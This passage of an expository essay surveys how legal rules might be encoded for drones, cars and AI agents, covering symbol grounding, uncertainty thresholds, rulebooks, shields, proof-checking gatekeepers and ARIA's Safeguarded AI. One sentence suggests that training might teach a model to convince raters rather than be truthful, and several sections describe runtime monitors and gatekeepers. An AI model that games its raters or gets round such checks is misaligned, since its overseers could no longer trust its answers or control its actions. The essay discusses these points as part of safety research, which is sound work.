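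*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) considers a jury whose experts rank values differently. If an argument is acceptable under every expert's ranking, as in the case of Hal and Carla, the jury doesn't need a common ranking. Otherwise, someone has to choose how to combine the rankings.

Keeping several sets of values works well where people can live under different rules. The two uHelp communities never had to agree on fairness, and neighbouring towns can have different energy policies. This approach helps less with a shared flight path, because the drone cannot take route A for one neighbour and route B for another on the same trip.

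The other reply is to use a democratic process. In a summary of research on alignment and values, Google DeepMind (2020) considers voting and broad deliberation more promising than mathematically merging preferences into one ranking, because they respect equality and can give the result legitimacy. Someone still has to decide who takes part. A citywide vote on the privacy weight would include many people who want quick test results and only a few who live under route B, while a vote limited to those few households would leave out the patients.

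If a hospital sets the weight, the households may have no say, because their gardens are outside its domain. They would have to rely on the city, whose norms also apply to the flight and whose council they help elect.

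## Connecting symbols to the physical world

A drone can apply the weight a city gives to privacy only if it can tell that it is over a garden. The city's norm uses the word "garden", and the drone has to identify one from a camera image, a satellite position and a map that may be out of date. Every term in an encoding, from "solid line" to "hospital", needs some connection to the world before it can affect what a machine does.

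### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language. A computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner, and any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it.

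A shared modelling language has the same problem. An HSML ontology might define an ambulance as a vehicle that carries patients and belongs to an ambulance service, then define "vehicle" and "patient" using further terms. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that formal notations such as first-order logic are as ungrounded as ordinary text. If two car makers adopt the same definition of "ambulance", their cars still can't recognise one from the definition alone.

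The usual reply was that engineers need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that this is almost the whole problem. In his proposal, a system stores copies of what its senses receive, which let it tell two views apart, and learns which features separate one category from others. The names of these categories are its basic symbols. It can then acquire new symbols from definitions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z".

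On this account, a shared language reduces the number of terms that engineers must connect to sensors, though they must still connect the basic ones. For example, a car that can already recognise vans, sirens and flashing lights could learn about a new type of emergency vehicle from a definition, without thousands of training pictures.

*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's problem ill-posed because it assumes a ready-made symbol system that must then be attached to reality. That may be a fair criticism of a theory of the mind, since children don't start with a finished vocabulary. But it doesn't remove the problem for HSML, because HSML's designers wrote the vocabulary first.

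Three connections are needed for a car to make way for an actual ambulance. The car's sensors must produce the right symbol. If another machine sends the symbol, the car must interpret it as the sender does. The vehicle must also have the legal status named in the rule.

### Ten metres from the zone

Deciding whether a drone is inside a forbidden zone looks like the easiest case of getting from sensor data to a symbol. Suppose a drone's receiver places it 10 metres outside a long, straight boundary. The receiver's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and nothing else suggests which side the drone is on. It is inside the zone if the reading is off by more than 10 metres in the wrong direction, which is two standard deviations:

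> chance of being inside = Φ(−10/5) = Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The chance is about 2.3%, so about 23 of every thousand flights with this reading would be breaking the law.

The law says "do not enter", which a drone either does or doesn't do. The software has only a probability, and needs a threshold at which to turn away. With the same receiver, different thresholds require these distances:

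| Accepted chance of being inside | Required reading outside the boundary |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2 m |
| 1% | 11.6 m |
| 0.1% | 15.5 m |
| 1 in a million | 23.8 m |

Choosing the strictest threshold everywhere would close airspace that is legally open. If a lawful corridor between two zones is 40 metres wide, a 0.1% threshold leaves a strip about 9 metres wide down the middle, and a threshold of one in a million leaves nothing. The last row is also the least reliable, because signals that bounce off buildings cause large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts.

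One way to set the threshold is to compare harms. Flying on makes sense if the chance that the drone is inside the zone, multiplied by the harm of being there, is less than the harm of a detour. If entering a helicopter's approach path is a thousand times as bad as the detour, the threshold is 0.1%, so the drone must turn away. If entering a privacy zone over a park is only twenty times as bad, the threshold is 5%, so the drone may continue on the same reading.

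Like numerical limits on wind and distance, these ratios are policy choices. A regulator could publish an acceptable probability with each zone, or state the rule in terms of the reading and the receiver's accuracy, so that operators can know whether a flight complies. Drawing a wider boundary would be easier, but it would require drones with excellent receivers to stay as far away as drones with poor ones.

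Rare categories such as "ambulance" are also difficult because most alarms can be false even when a detector catches nearly every real case. Suppose an ambulance needs to pass a car in one minute out of every 10,000. The car's siren detector catches 99% of these and gives a false alarm in one minute out of every 1,000. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real, so a car that crossed a solid line at every alarm would usually do so when no ambulance needed to pass.

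### When two machines use the same word

A symbol must also refer to the same things in machines from different makers. *Ontology matching* is the task of finding which terms in two vocabularies correspond. Software can compare the terms' names, their positions in each vocabulary's hierarchy, or the things they apply to. Comparing names is easy but risky, because two companies can mean different things by "ambulance".

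The third method is better for perception. Suppose two cars each classify the same 1,000 vehicles. Car A labels 60 as ambulances, and car B labels 50, all of which are among A's 60. B's term is narrower, so A can safely accept B's ambulance reports. B should not accept A's reports without checking, because B's classifier would reject one in six of them. Adopting HSML would give both cars the same term but would not make their classifiers agree, so the makers would still need to run this comparison.

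Friston and colleagues propose to solve the communication problem by giving agents parts of the same *generative model*, a world model that assigns probabilities to what an agent would sense in each possible situation. In their example, someone locked in a large dark room touches a tail, several legs and finally a trunk, and concludes that she is in there with an elephant. Six people spread around the room could reach the same conclusion much faster by telling each other what they feel. But because they don't share a brain, they can use each other's reports as evidence only if they have the same idea of a trunk and a common word for it.

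In this proposal, an agent's model consists of *factors*, such as beliefs about what an object is and where it is. The factors form a network and update one another by passing messages that summarise probabilities. Communication extends this network across machines, because two agents can hold copies of the same factor. Several drones might share a factor for "what is on the hospital's landing pad" without sharing their camera angles. Each agent should attend to the spatially addressed messages that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

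Sending probabilities helps near a boundary. "Outside the zone" omits the 2.3% chance of being inside it, whereas "10 metres outside, with a standard deviation of 5 metres" lets the receiver apply its own threshold.

Friston, Parr and colleagues demonstrated parts of this in simulation in *Federated inference and belief sharing* (2024). Three agents with different views of one scene broadcast their beliefs, which resolved their uncertainty about things that only one of them could see at a time. The researchers had given all three the same model and the same mapping from beliefs to speech. In a second simulation, a newcomer learned that mapping from agents who already used it, and in a third, three agents without a language developed one.

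The third simulation is the most relevant to grounding, because its agents developed their shared words themselves. But the meanings agents agree on may still not match those in the law. For example, a fleet of cars could settle on one signal for "vehicle with flashing lights" that covers both ambulances and breakdown trucks, even if the law treats them differently.

These simulations are a long way from "shared intelligence", Friston and colleagues' term for a network of cooperating people and machines. In their white paper, they rated the theory as established but both a proof of principle and deployment at scale as "aspirational", and gave a timeframe of eight years.

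Even with a common model, agents can combine their beliefs wrongly. Suppose three drones start from the same forecast, which makes it four times as likely that the landing pad is clear as that a helicopter is coming. Each drone then makes an observation that is twice as likely if a helicopter is coming, which lowers its odds on "clear" from 4:1 to 2:1. If the drones multiply their conclusions together, they get:

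> 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or a chance of about 89% that the pad is clear

Three separate signs of a helicopter have made them more confident that there is none. The mistake is that each conclusion already contains the forecast, so the drones have counted it three times. Counting it once gives:

> 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ = ½, or a chance of about 33% that the pad is clear

In *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026) prevent this by having robots send only the change that new evidence makes to their beliefs. The receiver does not need the sender's raw data or a model of the sender's sensors. They also correct a planning error in which every robot heads for the same informative spot because each counts the full benefit of exploring it. Their robots choose plans in turn and announce what evidence they expect to collect, so later robots can look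 elsewhere.

This method is useful for machines that already describe the world in the same terms. It assumes they start with the same belief about the same unknown quantity, so it can't detect that two robots mean different things by "clear". According to *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), earlier work on cooperation between such agents mostly assumed that they all had the same generative model. Competing manufacturers will rarely start with a shared model.

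### What makes a building a hospital

Even with better sensors and messages, an AI system must still determine legal status from physical facts. A building counts as a hospital because a health authority has licensed it or a statute defines it as one. If the licence lapses, the beds and scanners may look exactly the same the next day. During an epidemic, a decree can make a sports hall a hospital before anyone has altered the hall.

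The philosopher John Searle called these *institutional facts* and described their general form as "X counts as Y in context C". The forbidden zone is also an institutional fact. Its boundary exists only because an authority declared it, and a drone cannot see it in the air. The calculation with the satellite receiver therefore measured the distance to something the drone could know about only from a record.

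A shared language is most useful for institutional facts, because people create them largely by making records and declarations. A camera can't detect whether someone is licensed, but a machine can check a signed credential from the authority that issued the licence. In the Spatial Web, the Universal Domain Graph is supposed to hold the relationships needed for such checks. Harnad's problem is also milder here, because the meaning of "licensed operator" lies mostly in its connections to other legal terms, such as those for the body that grants the licence and the acts it allows. A formal ontology can represent those connections well.

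However, records can be wrong, and better sensors will not correct them. If the registry still lists a hospital that closed last year, the drone will avoid an empty building. An ambulance's status also changes within minutes, so a dispatcher would have to issue the credential at the start of each urgent call and withdraw it at the end.

The car must then match the credential to a particular vehicle. A valid signature received by radio shows that some ambulance nearby is on a call, but there may be two white vans behind the car. The number plate, the direction of the signal or a reported position could identify the right one. Each of these depends on sensors, so even with a perfect record, the car faces the same kind of uncertainty as the drone at the zone's edge.

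### Whether language models refer to anything

Manufacturers could also use a language model to connect a scene with the words of the traffic code, without a special notation. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model's words refer to anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates Harnad's puzzle for these systems. A language model represents words as vectors, whose values reflect which words people use together. If a vector relates only to other vectors, the model seems as unable to connect words to things as the learner with the Chinese dictionary.

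Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that researchers call grounding. A word can connect to a thing in the world, to sensory impressions, to other words, to an understanding shared by two speakers, or to entries in a database. They argue that only the connection to the world solves the grounding problem, because the others link one representation to another. Connecting words to camera images has the same limitation. In their thought experiment, a network trained on complete recordings of what millions of people have seen, heard and done would still be learning patterns in recordings, so adding pictures to text would not be enough to give its words reference.

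Their positive argument is, first, that text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have also only heard of it from others. Second, a representation must have a function it can fail to perform, and training can supply one. When human raters reward a model for truthful answers, the model acquires the function of describing the world correctly, so a false answer counts as a failure.

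This second part is weaker than it looks, because raters reward answers that seem true to them. The training may therefore give the model the function of convincing raters instead, which would lead to different answers when raters are mistaken.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that these models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. People connected words to the world through perception, action and giving reasons, and the models rely on the results. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", and human readers interpret its output as a claim about a city. If an internal state of the model tracks a feature of the world, that is only because the people who wrote the model's training text had already tracked that feature.

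Floridi and colleagues extend this argument to robots and systems with cameras, which they say process representations without experiencing the world. The argument is less convincing here, because a van in front of a car's camera causes the signal without a human describing the van first. Human brains also work with signals from the eyes, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why experience makes the difference. Their point about responsibility is stronger. A person who says that a van is an ambulance can be asked for reasons and blamed for being wrong, but when a car makes the same mistake, its maker is responsible.

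*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes other replies to the sceptics. One is that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which is plausible for "justice" or "prime number", since nobody learns these by having an object pointed out. Another is that a model's words refer to things because the community whose text it learned from used them that way. A third is that the question is empirical and should be settled by examining models' internal representations. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) maintains that neither looking up documents nor training on images has closed the gap between symbols and the physical world. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

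A car maker doesn't have to wait for this dispute to be resolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a representation can refer to something and still be wrong most of the time, as when a prey animal repeatedly mistakes harmless movements for a predator. Floridi and colleagues accept that an ungrounded model can be reliable on suitable questions. Neither view predicts how often a car will misclassify an ice-cream van as an ambulance. The maker can find that out only by testing.

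### Learning how the world behaves

Another approach is to let machines learn how their surroundings behave before anyone gives them a vocabulary. A machine with a learned world model can compare its predictions with later sensor readings, which a system given only definitions cannot do.

V-JEPA 2 is a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. *World Models* (2026) reports that after further training on fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, it could plan movements for real robot arms without training on the particular task. It predicts changes in a compressed internal representation, so it doesn't have to generate every pixel of future frames. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a method that generates images. Sixteen seconds is acceptable for moving a cup, but too slow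 for a car that needs to let an ambulance pass.

Later work uses larger models and covers more types of robot. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes world models with up to 8 billion parameters and about 2.87 million recorded movements from 12 types of robot. Such models are probably a better way to recognise vans and predict their paths than descriptions written by hand. However, their compressed representations contain no ready-made symbol for "solid line", so someone has to train another component on labelled examples. Two companies' models may also represent the same street quite differently, which brings back the matching problem.

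A world model can also look realistic but be inaccurate. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) distinguish between models that render convincing scenes, models that simulate how things behave, and models that plan actions. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. In one example, a model understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model learns to drive too fast, but still scores well if its makers test it in the same model.

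The same error would undermine a correct encoding of the German rule on following distance. The software would apply the right formula to a braking distance that was too short, and wrongly report that the car was keeping a lawful gap.

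## Making encoded rules guide an agent's choices

Even if the world model has the right braking distance and the software correctly reports that the car is following too closely, the report won't change how the car drives unless it affects the brakes. Engineers can make that connection by building a rule into the agent's preferences, ranking it among the constraints on the agent's plans, or requiring a proof of compliance before the agent acts.

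### A car that dislikes being honked at

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulate a car that must decide whether to cross a solid line for an emergency vehicle. Albarracin and Friston list VERSES among their affiliations. The paper borrows from the economic analysis of law, which asks how laws change what a rational person does. Constant and colleagues prefer the view that a law sets a context, which determines which preferences apply, over the views that it changes what people want or what they expect to happen if they act. In their view, for example, a company with an emissions allowance pursues profit as before until it reaches the limit, where the penalty can outweigh the gain.

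The simulated car can occupy four positions: the start, a decision point beside the line, the line itself, and a target lane on the right. At each step it either stays or steers. Its world model has three *state factors*: the car's position, whether the line rule lets it cross, and whether there is an emergency. The car must infer the legal context from the line's markings and the siren. It also hears other drivers' horns.

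Four sets of numbers define the model:

- *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. For example, the car hears a siren with a probability of 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise.
- *B* gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action.
- *C* gives the car's preferences among observations. The car mildly prefers the target lane in normal conditions and strongly prefers it in an emergency. It always dislikes horns.
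- *D* gives the car's initial beliefs, including a 12.5% chance of an emergency.

Before any siren, the odds of an emergency are 12.5 to 87.5, or 1 to 7. A siren is seven times as likely in an emergency as otherwise, so each one multiplies the odds by seven:

> after one siren: 1/7 × 7 = 1, or a 50% chance of an emergency
>
> after two independent sirens: 1/7 × 7 × 7 = 7, or an 87.5% chance

Two readings from the same microphone are hardly independent, though. If a siren on somebody's radio sets off the detector once, it will probably do so again half a second later, and a car that counts both readings as separate evidence will greatly overestimate the chance of an emergency. The prior is also high. If an ambulance needed to pass in only one minute out of 10,000, the car would need five independent siren detections before an emergency became more likely than not.

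The car then compares its plans by their *expected free energy*, *G*:

> *G* = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the observations the car expects under a plan diverge from the ones it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the car knew the true state. It raises the *G* of a plan that takes the car somewhere its camera cannot distinguish a solid line from a dashed one. The lower a plan's *G*, the more strongly the car favours it.

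When a plan leads to a certain outcome, its risk is ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the car's preferences assign to that outcome. In an example with invented preferences and no ambiguity, the preferences assign 95% to silence and 5% to a horn. They also assign 60% to the target lane in normal conditions and 99% in an emergency, and the rest to the car's own lane. Crossing a solid line always provokes a horn, so the risk of crossing in normal conditions is ln(1/0.05) + ln(1/0.60) = 3.51. When the car is unsure whether there is an emergency, the table averages the two contexts, weighted by their probabilities.

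| Chance of an emergency | *G* of crossing | *G* of staying | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.51 | 0.97 | Stay |
| 50% (one siren) | 3.26 | 2.81 | Stay |
| 87.5% (two sirens) | 3.07 | 4.20 | Cross |
| 100% | 3.01 | 4.66 | Cross |

With these preferences, the car switches once the probability reaches about 61%. A stronger dislike of horns would raise that threshold, and a stronger preference for clearing the lane in an emergency would lower it.

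Constant and colleagues ran their own version under seven conditions, each lasting ten decisions:

| Line | Emergency | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | No | Went to the decision point and kept its lane |
| Solid | Yes | Crossed, despite the horns |
| Dashed | No | Crossed |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed, with growing confidence |
| Solid, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed |
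| Solid, then dashed | Yes | Crossed the solid line, despite the horns |
| Solid, then dashed | Began partway through | Kept its lane slightly longer, then crossed |

These choices are sensible, but one line of ordinary code could produce all seven by having the car cross the line only if it is dashed or there is an emergency. The method may have an advantage in handling doubtful sirens, but the seven conditions barely test that. The simulation also has no oncoming traffic, so the car never has to choose between blocking an ambulance and hitting a lorry.

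A more serious weakness is that the car has no direct preference against crossing a solid line. The line rule affects only which markings the car sees and whether anyone honks, so the ban works entirely through the car's aversion to horns. On an empty road at night, a car that correctly predicted no honking would have no reason to stay in its lane. Honking is also not always a sign of lawbreaking, since drivers honk at people who keep to the speed limit. An engineer could add a direct preference against crossing, but would have to decide how strong to make it, because the traffic code's ban doesn't translate into a number.

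Constant and colleagues set the parameters by hand to illustrate the idea, and say the model is not designed to learn from experience. They suggest that a later version could learn its parameters from how often people do things. Their example is that pedestrians in France tend to ignore a red light when there is no danger, while those in Germany may tend to obey it. A car that learned this way would pick up local customs that might not match the law, such as speeding on a road where most drivers speed.

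### Ranking the rules

In a model like this, a strong enough preference can outweigh any rule. Engineers who don't want that can rank the rules instead. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving-car company nuTonomy did this. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that scores a possible course of events. Zero means the car complied, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess, so a car that has to speed does so as little as possible.

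The planner needs a set of candidate plans, a prediction of what would happen under each, and the ranked rules. It compares two plans on the top rule and moves down the ranking only if they tie. Suppose the car has an ambulance behind it and two possible plans, each of which breaks one rule:

| Rule, from highest to lowest | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide (energy of impact) | 0 | 0 |
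| Make way for the ambulance (seconds of delay) | 12 | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line (seconds across) | 0 | 4 |

The plans tie on collisions. Crossing the line scores better on making way, so the planner chooses it without applying the line rule. Swapping the lower two rules would keep the car in its lane, much as reversing a priority can change the conclusion in defeasible logic. But the planner can always choose the least bad plan, even when every plan is unlawful.

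A strict ranking can also produce absurd choices, because it ignores how seriously each choice breaks each rule. With the ranking in the table, the car would drive across the line for a minute to save the ambulance half a second. An engineer could prevent this by scoring delays under two seconds as zero, but that means choosing another number that the law doesn't supply.

The way rules are ranked can affect who gets hurt. In one nuTonomy test, researchers made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse than those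 caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane, even though the impact would be faster. The second ranking protects the manufacturer from liability but puts the people in both vehicles at greater risk.

Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices alone. They want national or global regulations, developed after public debate, to fix the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability. Manufacturers could settle the rest. This is possible because a rulebook may leave two rules unranked. If a regulator doesn't say whether keeping clear of a parked van matters more than staying in lane, each manufacturer can decide. nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

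### How well rulebooks match people's judgement

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules and sorted them into seven groups, such as safety and passenger comfort, so that users could rank groups instead of single rules. They tested a version with five of the groups on an existing set of 92 traffic situations, in which people had said which of two ways of driving they preferred. This version agreed with the majority in about 81% of comparisons, which is a good result because the typical annotator did so only about 84% of the time.

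Some of the disagreements came from using one ranking everywhere. In one situation, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Under the rulebook, the car would swerve to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Letting the ranking vary by situation raised agreement to 85–86%. Some gain was inevitable, because the researchers chose each ranking to fit the same judgements they scored it on. On a real road, the car would have to identify the situation before it could select a ranking.

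Small changes in how the researchers defined a rule also affected the rulebook's decisions. One changed how the software sorted nearby vehicles into those in front, to the left and to the right. It altered only 23 of the rulebook's choices, but it changed which rule was decisive in 251 comparisons. Two cars could therefore drive almost identically but have different explanations for their choices.

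Chang and colleagues also used the rules to look for failures in two simulated driving systems, one that tracked a given path and one trained by reinforcement learning. Both broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of the samples, depending on the type of scenario. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving, because the software was searching for failures and a breach of any rule counted. The results show that a rulebook can be used to test a car's driving even if the car doesn't use one to plan.

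The original rulebooks also assume that each plan has a known outcome. In practice, the planner might have only a probability, such as a one-in-a-million chance that crossing the line leads to a collision. If avoiding collisions always came first, even that chance could keep the car behind the line with an ambulance waiting. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend the method to uncertain outcomes, but someone still has to decide how small a risk must be before the car may ignore it.

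A planner also needs to look far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a road with a no-overtaking sign further on. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead detects the problem when the car is near the sign and still beside the truck, too late to avoid breaking the rule. The proposed system reacts as soon as the sign is within sensor range and moves the car back to the right in time.

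### Blocking forbidden actions

Rulebooks require access to the planner, which is difficult if the planner is a large neural network or another company's product. A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that would lead to a violation. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), shields treat the agent's policy as a black box and interfere as little as possible. They intervene only when the agent would otherwise be certain to break the rule, now or later.

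*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds such a shield from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. Before the agent runs, the software finds the states from which the agent can still avoid breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that keep the agent in those states.

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a forbidden zone 35 metres away and needs 20 metres to stop. After one more second it will be 25 metres away and still able to stop, so the shield allows it to continue. Another second at that speed would leave it only 15 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the shield makes it brake at 25 metres. A program that checked only whether the drone was inside the zone would react too late. In practice, the shield would also need a margin for position error.

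The 2017 paper tested shields on agents that were still learning, and in most cases the shield improved their learning. According to the paper, the main drawback is that a shield requires some model of which actions are unsafe and when.

Shields suit prohibitions that the agent can always obey, such as a ban on entering an airspace. They work less well for the car and the ambulance, where staying breaks one rule and crossing breaks another. A shield that enforced both rules would block every action, so it would need a ranking of the rules like the one in a rulebook.

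### Proof before action

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more demanding standard for powerful AI systems. They argue that testing can miss serious failures, and that developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Their approach combines a mathematical world model with a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then checks whether the system, or a plan it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model.

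The result can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Agustín Martinez Suñé, who now works on the programme described below, made this point in reply to a critic who thought the approach was meant to guarantee a failure rate of zero. For example, a specification for the hospital's airspace might require the chance of a drone coming within 150 metres of a landing helicopter to be below one in a million per flight.

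For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a rulebook as the specification. The world model would describe the car's parts, other road users, the road and the weather. Monitors would check during each journey that the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system with a shorter list of core safety rules would take over.

They grade specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A hand-written encoding of some traffic rules would be about level 3. Level 4 combines formal rules with neural networks that recognise human concepts, so a rule about ambulances could use a trained classifier to detect them. A proof about that rule would hold only for things the classifier labels as ambulances.

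Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, has explained how a proof could control what an AI does. The AI must submit a proof with its plan, and a simple program called a *gatekeeper* lets the plan go ahead only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, so the gatekeeper can be small enough for people to inspect. The hospital's server could work this way, admitting only drones that submit a valid proof with their request. It would also have to confirm that the proof was about the drone making the request and not a different model.

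### ARIA's shared language for proofs

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build the tools for this in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024. One of the programme's original aims was an "extendable, interoperable language and platform" for world models, specifications and proof checking. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the researchers must produce a dissertation-length definition of the language or languages, for use by teams of people and later by AI systems.

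Like HSML, the plan seeks a common notation and draws on category theory. But HSML describes entities and what they may do, while ARIA's language is meant to describe how systems behave in enough detail to prove things about them. Scientists already use many specialised notations for this, such as differential equations for continuous motion and Markov processes for random changes. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann argues that choosing any one of them would limit what the tools could be used for. ARIA therefore wants a common foundation in which people can express and combine these notations. One model of a drone could then contain the physics of flight, random gusts, and a neural network that controls the motors.

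The programme has changed since it began. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI that could use the tools, but now thought that many of the necessary abilities would arrive without one. ARIA cancelled the team and moved the £18 million set aside for it into the tools. It later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. Ammann also reports that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

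ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. Existing projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. For one of these, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. In May 2026, a reference definition of the language was still a goal. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

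The move to cybersecurity makes sense, because a program's code already describes much of what the program will do. An earlier American research programme showed that software with formal proofs could withstand sustained attacks, even aboard a helicopter. But because of the move, ARIA's best-funded demonstrations will not show whether a machine can prove that it will obey traffic or airspace law.

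### Whether the proof holds on the road

The main objection to this approach is that a proof is only as reliable as its world model and specification. If the model leaves out black ice, the car can skid into a van despite a valid proof that it would stop. If the specification measures harm by a proxy, such as distance from pedestrians, a capable planner may satisfy the measure and still hurt someone. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and say that specifications may have to be very accurate when an AI is good at planning.

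The first problem is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the chance that the world model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a plan proved safe for *n* steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

> (1 − *ε*)^*n*

For a ten-minute drone flight with one step per second, *n* is 600. If *ε* is one in 100,000, the guarantee is about 99.4%. If *ε* is one in 1,000, it falls to about 55%, even though the proof is equally valid. Knowing *ε* is difficult because engineers can't easily estimate the chance of something they failed to think of.

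Ammann answers the objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by arguing that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can examine them.

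Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, called the approach "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's post and said he wanted to see a demonstration. He doubts that anyone can build a model that is cautious enough to be correct and still precise enough to prove anything useful. He also argues that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its guarantee were real. This argument is weak because the guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, and a monitor can detect when they fail.

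His doubt about useful models is harder to answer, as the car behind the solid line shows. Suppose the car needs six seconds across the line to let the ambulance pass and travels 60 metres in that time, while a lorry approaches from 200 metres away. If the model assumes that drivers obey the 80 km/h limit, the lorry can cover at most 133 metres, and the verifier can prove that the two will not meet. If the model allows for a driver doing 100 km/h, the lorry could cover 167 metres, and no such proof exists. A model that allowed for every speed a lorry can reach would keep the car in its lane almost whenever a lorry was in sight.

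Ammann herself says that the approach works best where the science is well understood, and less well where the result depends on what individual people do. It therefore suits the drone in a controlled air corridor better than the car in traffic. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience, in a form that software can analyse and with a measured error. This could give engineers a better estimate of how fast lorries go on a particular road, but not a speed that no driver will ever exceed.

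A backup controller would let the car rely on a less cautious model. The verifier would only have to prove that the car could return to its lane at any point during the manoeuvre, rather than prove the whole manoeuvre safe in advance. The car could start to cross on the assumption that the lorry is obeying the speed limit, measure the lorry's speed, and pull back if the lorry is going too fast. This works only while the gap the car left is still open, and the ambulance may already be moving into it.

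## Formal rules compared with rules in ordinary language

Rulebooks, shields and proofs require rules written in a formal notation. A car maker could skip that step by giving a language model the traffic code in English and asking it whether the car may cross the line. Friston and colleagues doubted in 2022 that language models understood English well enough for this. In 2023, VERSES argued that AI systems could apply rules themselves only with a standard machine language. The models of 2026 are a fair test of both views, because their developers already steer them largely with written English.

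### Principles written by companies

Anthropic has written a document of principles for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use such documents. During training, people or another AI model compare the system's answers with the principles, and the developer adjusts the system so that later answers follow the principles more closely. Some systems also consult the document while working out a reply.

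Written principles can conflict, as laws do. The Model Spec ranks its rules in a "chain of command", much as *r2* > *r1* ranks the ambulance rules, but the model must interpret sentences to apply the ranking. The first version of Anthropic's constitution (2023) took principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and gave little guidance on conflicts between them. The January 2026 version no longer includes those texts and is meant to provide that guidance.

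Kolt and his co-authors object that companies write these documents with little public input and that the guidance in them is thin. The Model Spec illustrates "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios, whereas courts have worked out the meaning of many legal terms through real disputes.

### Following the law itself

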